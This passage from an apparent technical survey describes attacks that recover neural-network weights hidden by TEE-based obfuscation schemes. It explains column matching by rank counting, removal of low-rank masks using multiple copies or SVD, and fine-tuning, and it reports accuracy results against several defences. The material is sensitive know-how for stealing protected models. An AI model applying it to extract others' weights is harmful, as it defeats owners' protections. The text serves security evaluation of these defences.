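To match columns between two copies, the attacker takes a batch of 80 from each and finds how many of the 160 are independent, meaning the size of the largest set in which no column is a combination of the others. Suppose each mask uses two secret vectors. If both batches come from the same 80 private columns, the count is 80 + 2 + 2 = 84. If one batch includes five private columns that the other lacks, the count is 89. The attacker swaps columns until the count falls to 84, then finds the exact pairs by removing one column from each batch at a time.

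With four copies in the same order, the attacker can remove the low-rank masks. Each copy hides the private columns only along its own secret vectors, so another copy with different vectors reveals the hidden part. ArrowRevelio has to fill in that part from the public checkpoint, but Collapse can recover it from the private model.

The rest of the attack resembles the older one. The attacker matches the columns to the public checkpoint, looks for single weights that differ unusually from it, and replaces those with the public values. The attacker then corrects the remaining errors with a short training run, using at most 1% as many labelled examples as the owner had.

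Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights. The table shows the average accuracy of the attacker's models.

| Scheme | Operations | Training from the disguised weights | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | sparse mask | 39.61% | 90.54% |
| LoRO | low-rank mask | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| TSQP | scaling | 40.46% | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | reordering | 41.04% | 90.59% |
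| ArrowCloak | low-rank mask, scaling, reordering | 40.97% | 90.33% |
| All four operations | | 39.69% | 89.97% |
| No protection | | | 91.11% |
| Black-box baseline | | | 62.51% |

Combining all four operations lowered the attacker's accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with using any one alone. On BERT-Base, Collapse aligned every column, recovered 99.97% of the low-rank mask and found more than 99% of the sparse changes.

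Frequent key changes therefore weaken some of these schemes, since each change gives the attacker another copy to compare. Keeping one key doesn't solve the problem, because ArrowRevelio breaks ArrowCloak from a single copy. In the tests, the sparse mask stayed the same in every copy. Zhou and colleagues outline a version of the attack for sparse masks that also change, but report no results for it.

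Like the earlier attack, Collapse needs the public checkpoint. All ten tasks were classification tasks. Each figure in the table comes from a single run per combination, so the small differences between schemes mean little.

### Mixing rows and columns

Zhou and colleagues' own reply is the scheme that keeps the old masks but also combines columns in pairs and mixes the rows in the same way, which the four old operations can't do. The TEE also has to mix the input values to match the rows.

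The extra work is small relative to the prototype's running time. One block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. However, preparing the inputs took more than twice as long as with the four old operations.

On average, Collapse did no better against this scheme than the black-box baseline, but results varied widely between tests. On CIFAR-100, it reached 53.40%, well below the baseline's 68.44%. With the smaller Qwen2.5 model, it beat the baseline on SST-2 (66.94% against 51.17%) and QNLI (70.75% against 62.11%). A thief can always ignore the disguised weights and use the baseline method, so results below the baseline don't offset results above it. If the lower results are raised to match the baseline, the average across the nine tests rises from 1.00 to about 1.06 times the baseline.

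The low-rank mask also adds less protection to the new scheme than it seems to. Mixing rows and columns leaves the mask low-rank, so an attacker could probably still find it by SVD and remove it. The scheme's security would then depend mainly on the mixing, which nobody has tested against an attack designed for it.

### Letting the GPU handle the mask

Another way to make a complicated mask practical is to have the GPU calculate the mask's effect too. ShadowNet does this with some of its masks, but the GPU then needs information about them, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the attacker can read it there.

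*MirageNet* divides the work in a similar way for convolutions. The GPU applies a set of damaged kernels to the input, and separately applies a smaller set of "patches" once per layer, shared by all output channels. The TEE multiplies the patch results by secret coefficients, uses them to correct the results from the damaged kernels, and then restores the order of the channels and kernels. It also adds one-time pads to some of the values. The aim is for the TEE's work to take only microseconds per layer.

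If the repair simply adds the combined patches, the scheme is a low-rank mask whose coefficients are secret but whose vectors an attacker can read. The attacker wouldn't need SVD to find the directions to remove. The reordered kernels would make matching harder, but matching has worked against reordering before.

Amulet avoids most exchanges between the two processors. The TEE disguises the input and restores the final output, while the GPU runs all the disguised layers in between. Mao and colleagues offer a proof, based on information theory, that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the original ones. Such a proof can hold for one matrix at a time, but hardly for all the layers together, because they still carry out the private model's computation on disguised inputs. A thief might leave the weights disguised and train small extra layers to translate the inputs and outputs.

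*Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025) inserts small extra layers that reduce accuracy to about chance for anyone without the TEE's corrections. This drop measures how much the layers disrupt the model, not how well they resist attack. TransLinkGuard's disguise also reduced accuracy to chance before attackers matched its columns.

Neither Collapse nor ArrowRevelio has been tried on Amulet, MirageNet, Phantom or SLIM. Some of their disguises fall outside the four operations, so an attacker would have to adapt the existing methods first.
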